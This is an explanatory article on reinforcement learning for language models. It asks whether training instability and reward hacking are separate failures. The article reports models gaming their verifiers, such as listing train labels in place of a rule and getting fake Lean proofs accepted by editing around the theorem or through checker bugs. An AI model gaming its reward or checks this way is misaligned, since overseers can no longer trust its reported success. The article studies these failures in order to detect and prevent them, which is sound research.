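# Does reinforcement learning become unstable when the reward cannot be gamed?

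## How reward training works and the two ways it fails

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does. A language model writes answers, something scores them, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text, to improve the model's mathematics, programming and use of tools.

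The score is called the reward, and it has two common sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automated checker called the verifier supplies the reward, for instance by comparing a final number with an answer key or running a program against tests.

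Reward training fails in two well-known ways. It can become unstable, meaning that the model's answers narrow to a single pattern, the updates grow uncontrollably, or performance drops sharply. The model can also raise its score in ways the designers did not want, which is called reward hacking. Engineers often see both together, and it is not obvious whether they are separate problems. One direct test is whether training still becomes unstable when reward hacking is impossible.

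### One training step

The model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A response sampled from the policy during training is called a rollout.

A common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. In each step, the software uses a copy of the current policy to sample a group of rollouts for each prompt, and the verifier or reward model scores every rollout. The software then calculates how much better or worse each rollout did than the rest of its group, changes the model's weights accordingly, and starts again with the changed model. The original experiment sampled 64 rollouts per question and made one update per batch.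 More recently, *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sampled 16 rollouts for each of 128 problems and made four updates before sampling again.

The comparison within the group is the advantage. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

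Suppose the group has four rollouts and only one reaches the right answer, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for the correct rollout and 0.0625 for each wrong one. The four squared distances average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. The correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. The four advantages sum to zero.

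Implementations scale the advantages differently. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) computes the standard deviation as above. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) uses the sample version, which divides by three instead of four and makes the advantages 1.5 and −0.5. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are 0.75 and −0.25. The ratio is three to one in all of these, but the size of the advantages differs, which matters when comparing learning rates across papers.

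This formula gives rare successes a large weight. A single correct answer in a group of 64 gets an advantage of about 7.9. If a group's rollouts are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. For this reason, Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book of lessons from failed training runs, warns engineers to watch the spread of rewards within groups, since the average reward doesn't show whether a learning signal exists.

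The update then raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in rollouts with negative advantage. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a muddled paragraph in a correct answer becomes more likely too.

Because the software may make several updates on one batch, the policy moves away from the copy that wrote the rollouts. GRPO tracks this with a ratio for each token, $\rho_{i,t}=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, the token's probability under the policy now over its probability when the copy wrote it. The training objective is

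$$\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big\}\right],$$

where $|o_i|$ is the length of rollout $i$ in tokens. The last term is a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The part with "min" and "clip" is clipping. Take $\varepsilon=0.2$ and a token in the correct rollout that had probability 0.30 when sampled. While its probability rises towards 0.36 the objective keeps improving. Past 0.36 the ratio exceeds 1.2, the objective goes flat, and that token stops contributing to the update. A token with the same probability in a wrong rollout stops contributing once it falls below 0.24. If a token has moved the wrong way, say a token from the correct rollout has dropped to 0.15, the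 minimum selects the unclipped term and the update can still bring it back.

Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability past a set limit, but updates to other tokens can still move it further. *OR Else* (2026) notes that clipping does not by itself impose a formal limit on how far the policy moves. On the first update after sampling, every ratio equals 1, so clipping has no effect. Clipping also leaves more room for likely tokens to rise. A token at probability 0.80 can rise to 0.96 before it reaches the limit, while a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012.

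### Entropy and the three uses of KL divergence

Policy entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are. For one token position it is $H=-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$, summed over the possible next tokens. If four tokens each have probability 0.25, the entropy is log 4, or 1.39 with natural logarithms. If one token has probability 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. If one token has probability 1, the entropy is zero and the policy is deterministic. Engineers usually plot the average over all token positions in the rollouts. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines entropy this way. Chen and colleagues define it over whole responses instead, so their numbers are on a different scale.

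The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another: $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$. Say a model split its probability evenly between two tokens and now gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence of the new distribution from the old one is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or 0.37. The divergence of the old distribution from the new one is 0.51, so the order matters. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero.

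Papers write "the KL" for three different comparisons, and a good deal of confusion comes from this.

The KL from the starting model measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. It is the penalty term in the objective above, and *DeepSeekMath* gave it a weight β of 0.04. In that paper's iterative variant, the software periodically resets the reference to the current policy, so a small KL no longer means that the model is close to where it began. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that many recent runs drop the penalty, on the argument that good reasoning may require moving far from the starting model. Dong and colleagues drop it too.

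The KL from the previous policy measures how much the current policy differs from the copy that generated the current batch. Clipping is meant to keep this difference small, but many small steps can still take a model very far from its starting point.

Most systems use one program to sample rollouts and another to train on them. The two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with the same weights, which is called the training-inference mismatch. The KL divergence between their probabilities should be zero, because both run the same model, but in practice it is not.

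Even within one of these comparisons, a large value can mean that the policy has learned a lot, found an exploit or collapsed, because any of these can move it far from the starting model.

### Three things people call instability

Entropy collapse is a rapid fall in policy entropy towards zero. In the typical case Verma describes, average entropy falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05 somewhere between steps 20 and 50. For a choice between two tokens, that is roughly the difference between an 86–14 split and a 99–1 split. When the rollouts in a group become identical, they get identical rewards, so the advantages vanish and learning stops. The reward need not fall. The model may simply be stuck with its current behaviour, and whether that counts as a failure depends on how good that behaviour is. Chen and colleagues review work by researchers who try to keep entropy up and by others who lower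 it on purpose and get better scores.

Divergence and gradient spikes are sudden jumps in how far the policy moves or in the size of the update. Verma gives an extreme example from GSPO, a relative of GRPO that computes one ratio for the whole response instead of one per token. GSPO needs a clipping range of about 0.0003 to 0.0004. If an engineer leaves GRPO's value of 0.2 in place, the gradient norm reaches about a million on the first step and the loss becomes NaN (not a number). This happens before the policy has had time to learn an exploit, so some instability has nothing to do with hacking, although the cause in this case is obvious.

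Sudden collapse is a sharp and often irreversible fall in the reward itself. Verma describes runs that looked healthy for about 80 steps and then crashed before step 200, because the learning rate stayed at its peak while entropy was dropping. In those runs, one kind of instability led to another, but they can also occur separately. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports collapses in which the reward and the gradient norm went wrong together, and also a run in which the reward slid to roughly 0.4 with no comparable spike in the loss. In another run, the KL from the previous policy stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling, so an engineer watching only the KL would have missed the problem.

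So "training was stable" is an incomplete statement until it is clear which of these the researchers measured.

### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare two reward functions, one that stands for what the designers want and a proxy that training uses. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average totals that a policy $\pi$ earns under each. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

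$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward and a true reward are a hackable pair if switching from one policy to another can improve the proxy score while worsening the true one. The paper's example is a robot that should clean three equally important rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, but lower on the true reward. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is not hackable.

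The same check works on a language-model reward. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* uses a common reward that gives 1 point for a correct answer plus 0.2 for putting a final answer in a box. A policy that always boxes its answer and is right 10% of the time averages 0.30. A policy that is right 20% of the time, but boxes its answer only when it is right, averages 0.24, so the less accurate policy scores higher. GRPO would also respond to the box more strongly than the 0.2 suggests. If all four answers in a group are wrong and only one has a box, the rewards are 0.2, 0, 0, 0, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages as rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0. The definition concerns only what could happen under a reward, so training on this one will not necessarily go wrong, and boxing is mostly harmless.

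Reward hacking happens when the measured reward rises while the intended outcome gets worse. A reward is ungameable if no policy can score higher than another while doing worse at the intended task.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) later counted a policy as hacking only if it ends up with less true reward than the base policy it started from. If a model starts at 40% accuracy, climbs to 60%, then slips to 55% while its measured reward keeps rising, the slip is a reversal of the kind Skalse and colleagues describe. It is not hacking by the *Correlated Proxies* definition, because 55% is still above 40%. Skalse and colleagues' definition is more useful for separating hacking from instability because it looks at the direction of change during the run, so a model that gets worse by exploiting its reward counts as hacking even if it is still better than when it started.

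### Why people treat the two failures as one

Entropy collapse and reward hacking are easy to confuse, partly because their symptoms look alike. Verma's catalogue lists spikes in KL and identical outputs under entropy collapse, and rising KL and nonsensical or looping outputs under reward hacking. An engineer who sees a model keep repeating a sentence unlike anything the starting model would write could be looking at either failure.

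Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, studied proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm GRPO is based on, with a learned reward model. They found what they called pattern collapse, in which the policy settled on particular patterns that earned abnormally high scores, though people and GPT-4 did not find the answers better. The problem was visible in the KL divergence from the starting model, in response length, which grew, and in perplexity (a measure of how surprising the text is to the model), which fell, but not in the reward curve. The researchers discussed instability and pattern collapse together, traced both to over-optimization, and proposed a KL penalty as the remedy for both. They wrote that the penalty keeps the policy exploring and keeps its outputs close to the text the reward model saw in training. Continued exploration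 guards against entropy collapse, and staying close to that text guards against exploitation.

In that study, however, the training loss converged smoothly while the policy was exploiting the reward model. The run was stable by that measure, and only the other signals changed.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still gives the KL term both jobs. It calls the term the trust region of RLHF, a phrase from the theory of stable updates, and then explains that without the term the policy can exploit the reward model. *OR Else* separates the jobs by using the starting model to anchor the policy and the previous policy to define the local step. The word "instability" can also blur the distinction. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wang, Tian and colleagues describe hacking as a "structural instability" of training on proxies, by which they mean that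 a simplified reward encourages exploitation as optimization gets stronger, not that gradients spike.

Some runs give stronger evidence than shared symptoms that the two failures are one phenomenon, because in them the collapse was itself the hack. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested rewards based on the model's own confidence rather than on a check of the answer. With a reward based on token-level entropy, accuracy peaked at 16.6% around step 30 and fell to 13.9% by step 160, while responses grew to about 8,100 tokens and entropy approached zero. When a reward favours confidence, a policy can exploit it by reducing its entropy to zero, so the exploit and the collapse are the same event.

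*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a collapse under a reward that was not designed to favour low entropy. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes the responses and a stronger teacher model's probabilities serve as the reward. The teacher assigned high advantages to degenerate responses that were rare at the start, training made them more common, and the run collapsed. When the researchers masked those responses out of the update, training recovered. This intervention supports the claim that a flaw in the reward caused the collapse in this setting.

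A collapse does not necessarily mean that the reward is flawed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes how, in theory, the reward can contribute to an abrupt change in the policy without being exploited. When quite different responses earn nearly equal rewards, a tiny disturbance can switch the policy from one to another. Even a perfectly accurate verifier routinely creates this condition, since it gives every correct solution the same reward of 1. Dong and colleagues say that loopholes in a verifier can disrupt stability, but they distinguish these from a problem in the update formula that can occur without any loophole.

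### A test in two directions

If instability and reward hacking are distinct, each should be able to occur without the other. That gives two things to look for.

If reward hacking causes all serious instability, training on a reward that cannot be gamed should not collapse unless someone makes a blunder like setting the wrong clipping value. If it collapses anyway, the cause lies in the sampling, the arithmetic, the update formula or the step size. It is hard to show that a reward cannot be gamed. Grading against an answer key comes close to ruling out gaming, but a format bonus or a careless rule for extracting the answer can make the reward gameable again.

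The other failure is reward hacking in a run where entropy, gradients, divergence and measured reward all look stable. To detect it, researchers need a measure of the intended outcome that is independent of the reward, because the reward curve of a successful hack looks like success. Verma's rule is to compare the reward with a separate held-out score. A gap between the two doesn't always mean hacking, and the same catalogue includes some of the exceptions. If the training and test software format the prompt differently, the reward rises and the held-out score falls even though the policy has exploited nothing. The same happens if the update mistakenly includes text that a search tool returned and teaches the model to recite it. When a gap appears, someone still has to read the rollouts to find the cause.

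Hacking raises the measured reward, so a run is not successfully exploiting the reward while its measured reward is crashing. An earlier exploit may still have led to the crash, as in the distillation case.

One clean example of each failure without the other is enough to show that they can occur separately, but it is little evidence of how often they do. The two could still be related. A hack may push a policy into a region where training breaks down, and a policy that has lost its entropy may get stuck on an exploit it would otherwise have abandoned.

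## Which rewards cannot be gamed

Researchers need an ungameable reward to find out whether training can collapse without reward hacking. A reward is ungameable if no policy can score higher on it than another policy while doing worse at the intended task. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) applies this definition to language models by averaging the reward and the true score over prompts and the responses a model samples.

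The test is hard to pass when policies can choose actions at random. The cleaning robot's reward, which counted the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen, passed earlier because the robot's policies involved no chance. Suppose one policy cleans the attic and bedroom 60% of the time and otherwise does nothing. It averages 1.2 points of reward and 1.2 clean rooms. A policy that always cleans the attic and kitchen averages 1 point and 2 clean rooms, so the first policy gets more reward for cleaning fewer rooms. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if policies can be random and some serve the goal better than others, a reward passes only when it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does or gives them all the same score.

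*Correlated Proxies* objects that this test is too restrictive, since hardly any reward used in practice could pass it. That matters to someone choosing a reward for a product, but the strictness is useful for explaining a collapse, because hacking can't be the cause if the reward passes. When a reward fails, someone still has to find out whether training could have reached the exploit.

### Rewards that can pass

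A reward that checks exactly the intended property cannot be gamed, as long as the model cannot alter the check. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. A short program can evaluate the expression and confirm that it uses each number once. If producing such an expression is the whole task, reward and success are equal for every response, so they rank all policies the same way. *Countdown-Code* also defines a second reward for the puzzle that comes from running files the model can edit, so a model can earn it without solving the puzzle.

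A random reward passes too. If the software flips a fair coin for each response, every policy has the same expected reward, 0.5. The software has to make a new flip each time, because if it computed the result from the text of the response, some responses would always be rewarded and a policy could learn to write them. The policy can still change under a random reward, because some rollouts in a group receive higher rewards by chance and the update favours them.

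A checker that makes mistakes can also pass, if its mistakes are random. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give the formula. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts (its false positives) and $\rho^-$ the share of correct ones that it rejects (its false negatives). If errors depend on nothing except correctness, the expected reward is

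$$\mathbb E[r\mid c]=\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,c.$$

If a checker has a 10% false positive rate and a 20% false negative rate, a policy with accuracy $a$ gets an average reward of $0.1+0.7a$, so a more accurate policy always has a higher average reward. If the two error rates add up to 1, the average reward doesn't depend on accuracy. If they add up to more than 1, less accurate policies get more reward on average. Even when they add up to less than 1, a policy can game the checker if the checker's errors depend on something the policy can change, such as wording or format.

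In experiments with a simulated true reward, researchers choose one reward model, called the gold model, and treat its score as the truth. A policy trained directly on that score cannot game it, because a higher score counts as doing better by definition. Many such experiments instead train on a weaker proxy, which can be gamed, and use the gold model only for measurement. Treating the gold score as the truth also doesn't guarantee that it matches what people want. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies trained against reasoning judges learned to game the gold judge as well, reaching an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark.

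A game score cannot be gamed only if the score itself is the goal. In chess, the goal is to win, and the result records whether the player won. In a boat-racing game that Skalse and colleagues cite, the designers wanted the boat to follow the course, but it went in circles collecting power-ups that earned points. They also cite a simulated runner that learned to cartwheel and scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the goal was a high score or a way of running that obeys physics. Researchers have to state the goal before the run, because otherwise anyone could claim afterward that the score was the goal, and nothing would count as an exploit.

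### A verifiable reward that models gamed

"Verifiable" means only that a program can compute the reward, but some researchers have taken it to mean that the reward can't be gamed. Gupta and Joshi mention a survey that presents RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking, and a training method whose developers call exact matching unhackable. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a counterexample in which the verifier worked exactly as programmed.

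One experiment used logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and labels each one eastbound or westbound, and the model must write a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier checks that the rule gives every train the right label. Some models listed the label of each train instead of writing a rule, and occasionally they made the list look like a rule. Such a list gets every label right but can't classify a new train.

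To catch this, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars and ran the same response again. A real rule still works because it refers to colours and lengths, but a list fails because it refers to names that no longer exist. They counted a response as a shortcut if it passed on the original puzzle and failed on the renamed one. The table gives the counts for the two harder tiers of 250 puzzles each.

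| Model | Shortcuts, medium tier | Shortcuts, hard tier | Hard puzzles truly solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B and 7B | 0 | 0 | 2% and 0% |
| Eight models without RLVR | 0 | 0 | 0–14% |

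On the hard tier, the label check would have credited GPT-5 nano with solving about 77% of the puzzles, but it had solved only 3%. Training with RLVR doesn't always produce the shortcut. OLMo-3 never used it, although OLMo-3.1 did after the same training for longer. The comparison between model families is weak evidence about the cause, because the models differ in many other ways and the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models.

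Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier. With the label check, rewards on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. Then the reward on the original puzzles kept rising while the reward on the renamed ones levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. When the verifier used renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero. The label check therefore caused the shortcut in this setting, with one kind of puzzle and one small model. The renaming check prevents that exploit but isn't a complete test of rule-finding, since a response that listed each train's full description instead of its name would still pass.

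### Answer keys, tests and format terms

Khalifa and colleagues say that in mathematics, checking final answers against a key is nearly the same as measuring the true objective. This is closer to true if the objective is a correct answer than if it is a sound argument.

*Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that models answered 117 of 146 olympiad-level problems correctly, but human reviewers found sound reasoning behind only 49.6% of those answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) gives a more reassuring result. Of the 24 responses it examines, all with a right answer and an error somewhere in the reasoning, only two lacked a valid argument for the answer. In eight others, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model repaired it, and in the remaining fourteen it concerned a side point or was too small to change the result. The two papers address different questions, and the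 second reports that its raters disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, so part of the contrast may come from what reviewers count as an error.

Lucky answers are more common on some tasks. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) points out that flawed reasoning is more likely to reach the right option when there are few options. With four, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes training examples on which correct answers came from poor reasoning throughout training. Correct answers reached by luck or poor reasoning are false positives if the task is to give a valid argument, but successes if the task is only to give the right final answer. In the second case, the reward can still be used to test whether collapse requires hacking.

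Rule-based answer checkers reject correct answers more often than they accept wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) counted 52 false negatives and no false positives from a rule-based checker on 500 mathematics problems. In one false negative, the answer key had 448/15625 and the model wrote the equivalent decimal, 0.028672. *TinyV* (2025) attributes most such rejections to differences in language, formatting and notation. Checkers reject more correct answers when the answers are more varied. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), rule-based checkers accepted less than 60% of correct answers on a dataset with less structured answers.

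Strictly, false negatives of this kind make a reward gameable. Suppose one policy is right 80% of the time but writes half its correct answers in a notation the checker rejects, so its average reward is 0.4. Another is right 60% of the time and always uses the accepted notation, so it averages 0.6 and scores higher despite being less accurate. In practice, training mostly pushes policies towards the accepted notation, and a wrong answer still earns nothing. Gupta and Joshi mention a policy that learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected English, which is odd, but a policy can do this and still try to solve the problem.

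False positives are more dangerous because they reward failure. Zero in 500 is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, and training may push a policy toward cases that ordinary responses rarely hit. One audit that Gupta and Joshi cite found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct value was 10,000 or more. Answer keys also contain mistakes. Language models used as judges do much worse. On the same 500 problems, the judge wrongly accepted 168 responses. Even a low error rate doesn't guarantee safety. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that overall error rates poorly predict what training will do, since the pattern of the errors matters. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the training record looks the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, so it can't be used to detect false positives.

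Programming tests fall between answer keys and judges because the computer runs the code, but a finite set of tests can't cover every input. In another audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker found patches known to be wrong that passed the tests for 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes attacking the verifier with generated inputs before training, which can find loopholes but can't prove that none remain.

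Format terms are easier to fix. In the earlier example of a bonus for boxed answers, a policy that was right 10% of the time outscored one that was right 20% of the time. *What Broke & Why* recommends multiplying the format term by correctness instead of adding it, so that a wrong answer gets no reward whatever its format. The two policies then average rewards of 0.10 and 0.20, so the more accurate one scores higher. But a correct answer without a box also gets no reward, so the change replaces a false positive with a false negative unless the box is part of the task.

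### Bugs in proof checkers

Formal proof looks like the safest kind of verification. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the model writes a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, stress that the kernel certifies only the formal statement. If someone translated the original problem into Lean badly, a valid proof may not establish what the problem asked for. For example, Lean's subtraction on natural numbers makes 2 − 3 equal 0, which can silently change what a problem means. Their audit of five benchmarks and their variants produced 4,833 findings, of which software could confirm 398. Many variants are copies of the same benchmark, so these counts don't give an error rate.

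The software around the kernel can also fail. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success even though the kernel had not checked a proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, depended on the bug. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) credits the model's developers with reporting the exploit.

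*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that the share of accepted proofs surged around step 80 of a training run. The reward program checked that the file compiled and that the target theorem was unchanged, but the model could edit everything around the theorem, so it could get fake proofs accepted without a bug in the kernel. The developers added a stricter inspection of the whole file and resumed training from step 80. They then tested 1,024 proofs from each version of the model. Of the proofs from the model trained on the old reward, 999 passed the old checks but only 286 passed the stricter one, so about 71% of the accepted proofs were fake. Of those from the model trained on the repaired reward, 702 passed the old checks and 499 passed the stricter one.

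Kernel bugs exist. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean (2026) release notes for 22 July. Hostile code in the same process could use it to get any statement accepted, though comparator, the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs, was immune. The Lean (2026) notes for a release six days later describe the fix for another bug, which worked even with comparator and which Ramana Kumar had exploited in a published AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to a developers' account quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the false proof also got past a week-old version of an independent checker because of an unrelated bug. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a fault outside the kernel that made Lean mark a nonsensical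 proof as checked.

None of the reports of these later bugs came from a training run. Both July kernel bugs require special code that runs while Lean processes the file, so a reward program that accepts only ordinary proof steps would block them. Still, people found all three bugs with AI help, so it is less safe to assume that a loophole is too obscure for a model to find.

### How safely each reward excludes exploitation

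This ranking orders rewards by how plausibly exploitation could explain a collapse, from least to most plausible.

| Reward | Can researchers exclude exploitation? | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with a fresh draw for each response | Yes, by arithmetic | The reward teaches no task, so a collapse may differ from one under a useful reward |
| Gold reward model, used directly for training | Yes, by stipulation | People might disagree with the gold score |
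| Exact check of a simple property, out of the model's reach | Yes, barring programming errors | The property may not be everything the designers wanted |
| Game result, where winning is the goal | Yes, barring bugs in the game | Points for anything other than winning reopen the question |
| Formal proof, with fixed statements, ordinary proof steps and two up-to-date checkers | Nearly | Badly translated statements and undiscovered bugs |
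| Answer key in mathematics | Mostly, if the goal is the final answer | Wrong keys, rejected correct answers and lucky guesses |
| Programming tests, partial checks such as Helff and colleagues' label check, and added format points | Only with a separate measure of success | Any input or property that the check leaves out |
| Language model as judge | No | Phrases and styles that win approval without a good answer |

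## What theory predicts when the reward is exact

An exact reward rules out reward hacking, but how the policy changes also depends on which policies earn the highest reward and how the updates move towards them. With a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty, a policy loses no reward by narrowing to one correct answer, and ordinary gradient updates tend to narrow it.

### Many policies share the top score

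Suppose a verifier gives 1 to every correct response and 0 to every wrong one. A policy's average reward is then the probability that it answers correctly. Most prompts have many correct responses, because a problem can be solved and the solution worded in different ways. Any policy that writes only correct responses averages 1, whether it always writes the same one or spreads its choices over a thousand. Infinitely many policies therefore reach the maximum reward, which Dymetman (2026) calls a degeneracy in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*.

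An exact reward therefore allows entropy collapse but doesn't require it. The objective doesn't push the policy towards a single answer, but if training happens to narrow the policy to one correct response, the reward doesn't fall and nothing acts to widen it again.

With graded rewards, by contrast, if a gold reward model scores one response above all the others, only a policy that always gives that response reaches the maximum expected reward. That policy has zero entropy, so a fall in entropy towards zero is not in itself a failure.

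### What a KL penalty changes

A KL penalty removes the tie. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\beta$ as in the GRPO objective, the quantity to maximize for one prompt is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

To find the maximum, write $r(y)$ as $\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and combine the logarithms:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

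The denominator is not a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to 1. Call its sum $Z$ and divide by it to get $\pi^*(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. Then

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the single best policy.

With a 0/1 reward, this formula multiplies the probability of every correct response by $e^{1/\beta}$, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The odds of a correct answer therefore rise by the same factor, while the correct responses' probabilities relative to one another do not change.

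Suppose the reference model gives three correct responses probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and spreads the other 0.90 evenly over nine wrong responses. With $\beta=0.5$ the factor is $e^2$, or 7.39. The odds of a correct answer rise from 0.11 to 0.82, which raises accuracy from 10% to 45%. The three correct responses then have probabilities of 0.271, 0.135 and 0.045, still in the ratio 6:3:1. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, accuracy approaches 100% and the three probabilities approach 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model, because sampling from the reference model and discarding the wrong responses would give the same distribution.

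Some fall in entropy is a normal part of learning. In this example, the entropy over whole responses falls from 2.39 to 0.90 with no loss of variety among the correct responses. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly attributes a drop in entropy under true rewards to the suppression of incorrect reasoning.

The same $\beta$ allows very different accuracy depending on the reference model. By Dymetman's calculation, the optimum has 90% accuracy when $\beta$ is about 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. *DeepSeekMath* uses a $\beta$ of 0.04, which would multiply the odds of a correct answer by $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. The comparison is rough because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, but a penalty this small hardly limits accuracy at the optimum.

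The KL penalty also does little to preserve variety. In the example, the KL divergence from the reference model is 2.30 for the filtered model and 2.81 for a policy that drops two of the three correct responses and always gives the most common one. With $\beta=0.04$, this difference reduces the objective by 0.02, as much as losing two percentage points of accuracy would.

### When training misses the optimum

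The derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution. Dymetman tested what happens when it can't, using a policy that wrote three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. The verifier accepted a sequence if the first and last tokens matched, so 9 of the 27 possible sequences were correct. The policy could choose the last token based only on the middle one, so it couldn't represent the filtered model. Training started from a reference model that was right about 35% of the time and used exact gradients, computed over all 27 sequences.

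The trained policy collapsed even though the reward and the gradient were both exact. With $\beta=0.2$, it put 97% of its probability on the sequences 000, 111 and 222. With $\beta=0.1$, it put 97% on 000 alone. With $\beta=0.01$, it put 99.6% on 000, and its entropy ended at about 0.04, compared with about 2.0 for the filtered model.

Dymetman attributes this to the restriction on the policy. A policy concentrated on a few correct sequences is easy to represent and nearly always right, so it scores best when the penalty is small. This explains the fall from nine sequences to three but not the fall from three to one. A restricted policy that is always right can use only one last token for each middle token, which limits it to three sequences. But it could still produce all three of 000, 111 and 222 by copying its first token twice. Such a policy can have a lower KL penalty than one that writes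 only 000, and so score higher on the same objective, but gradient ascent didn't find it.

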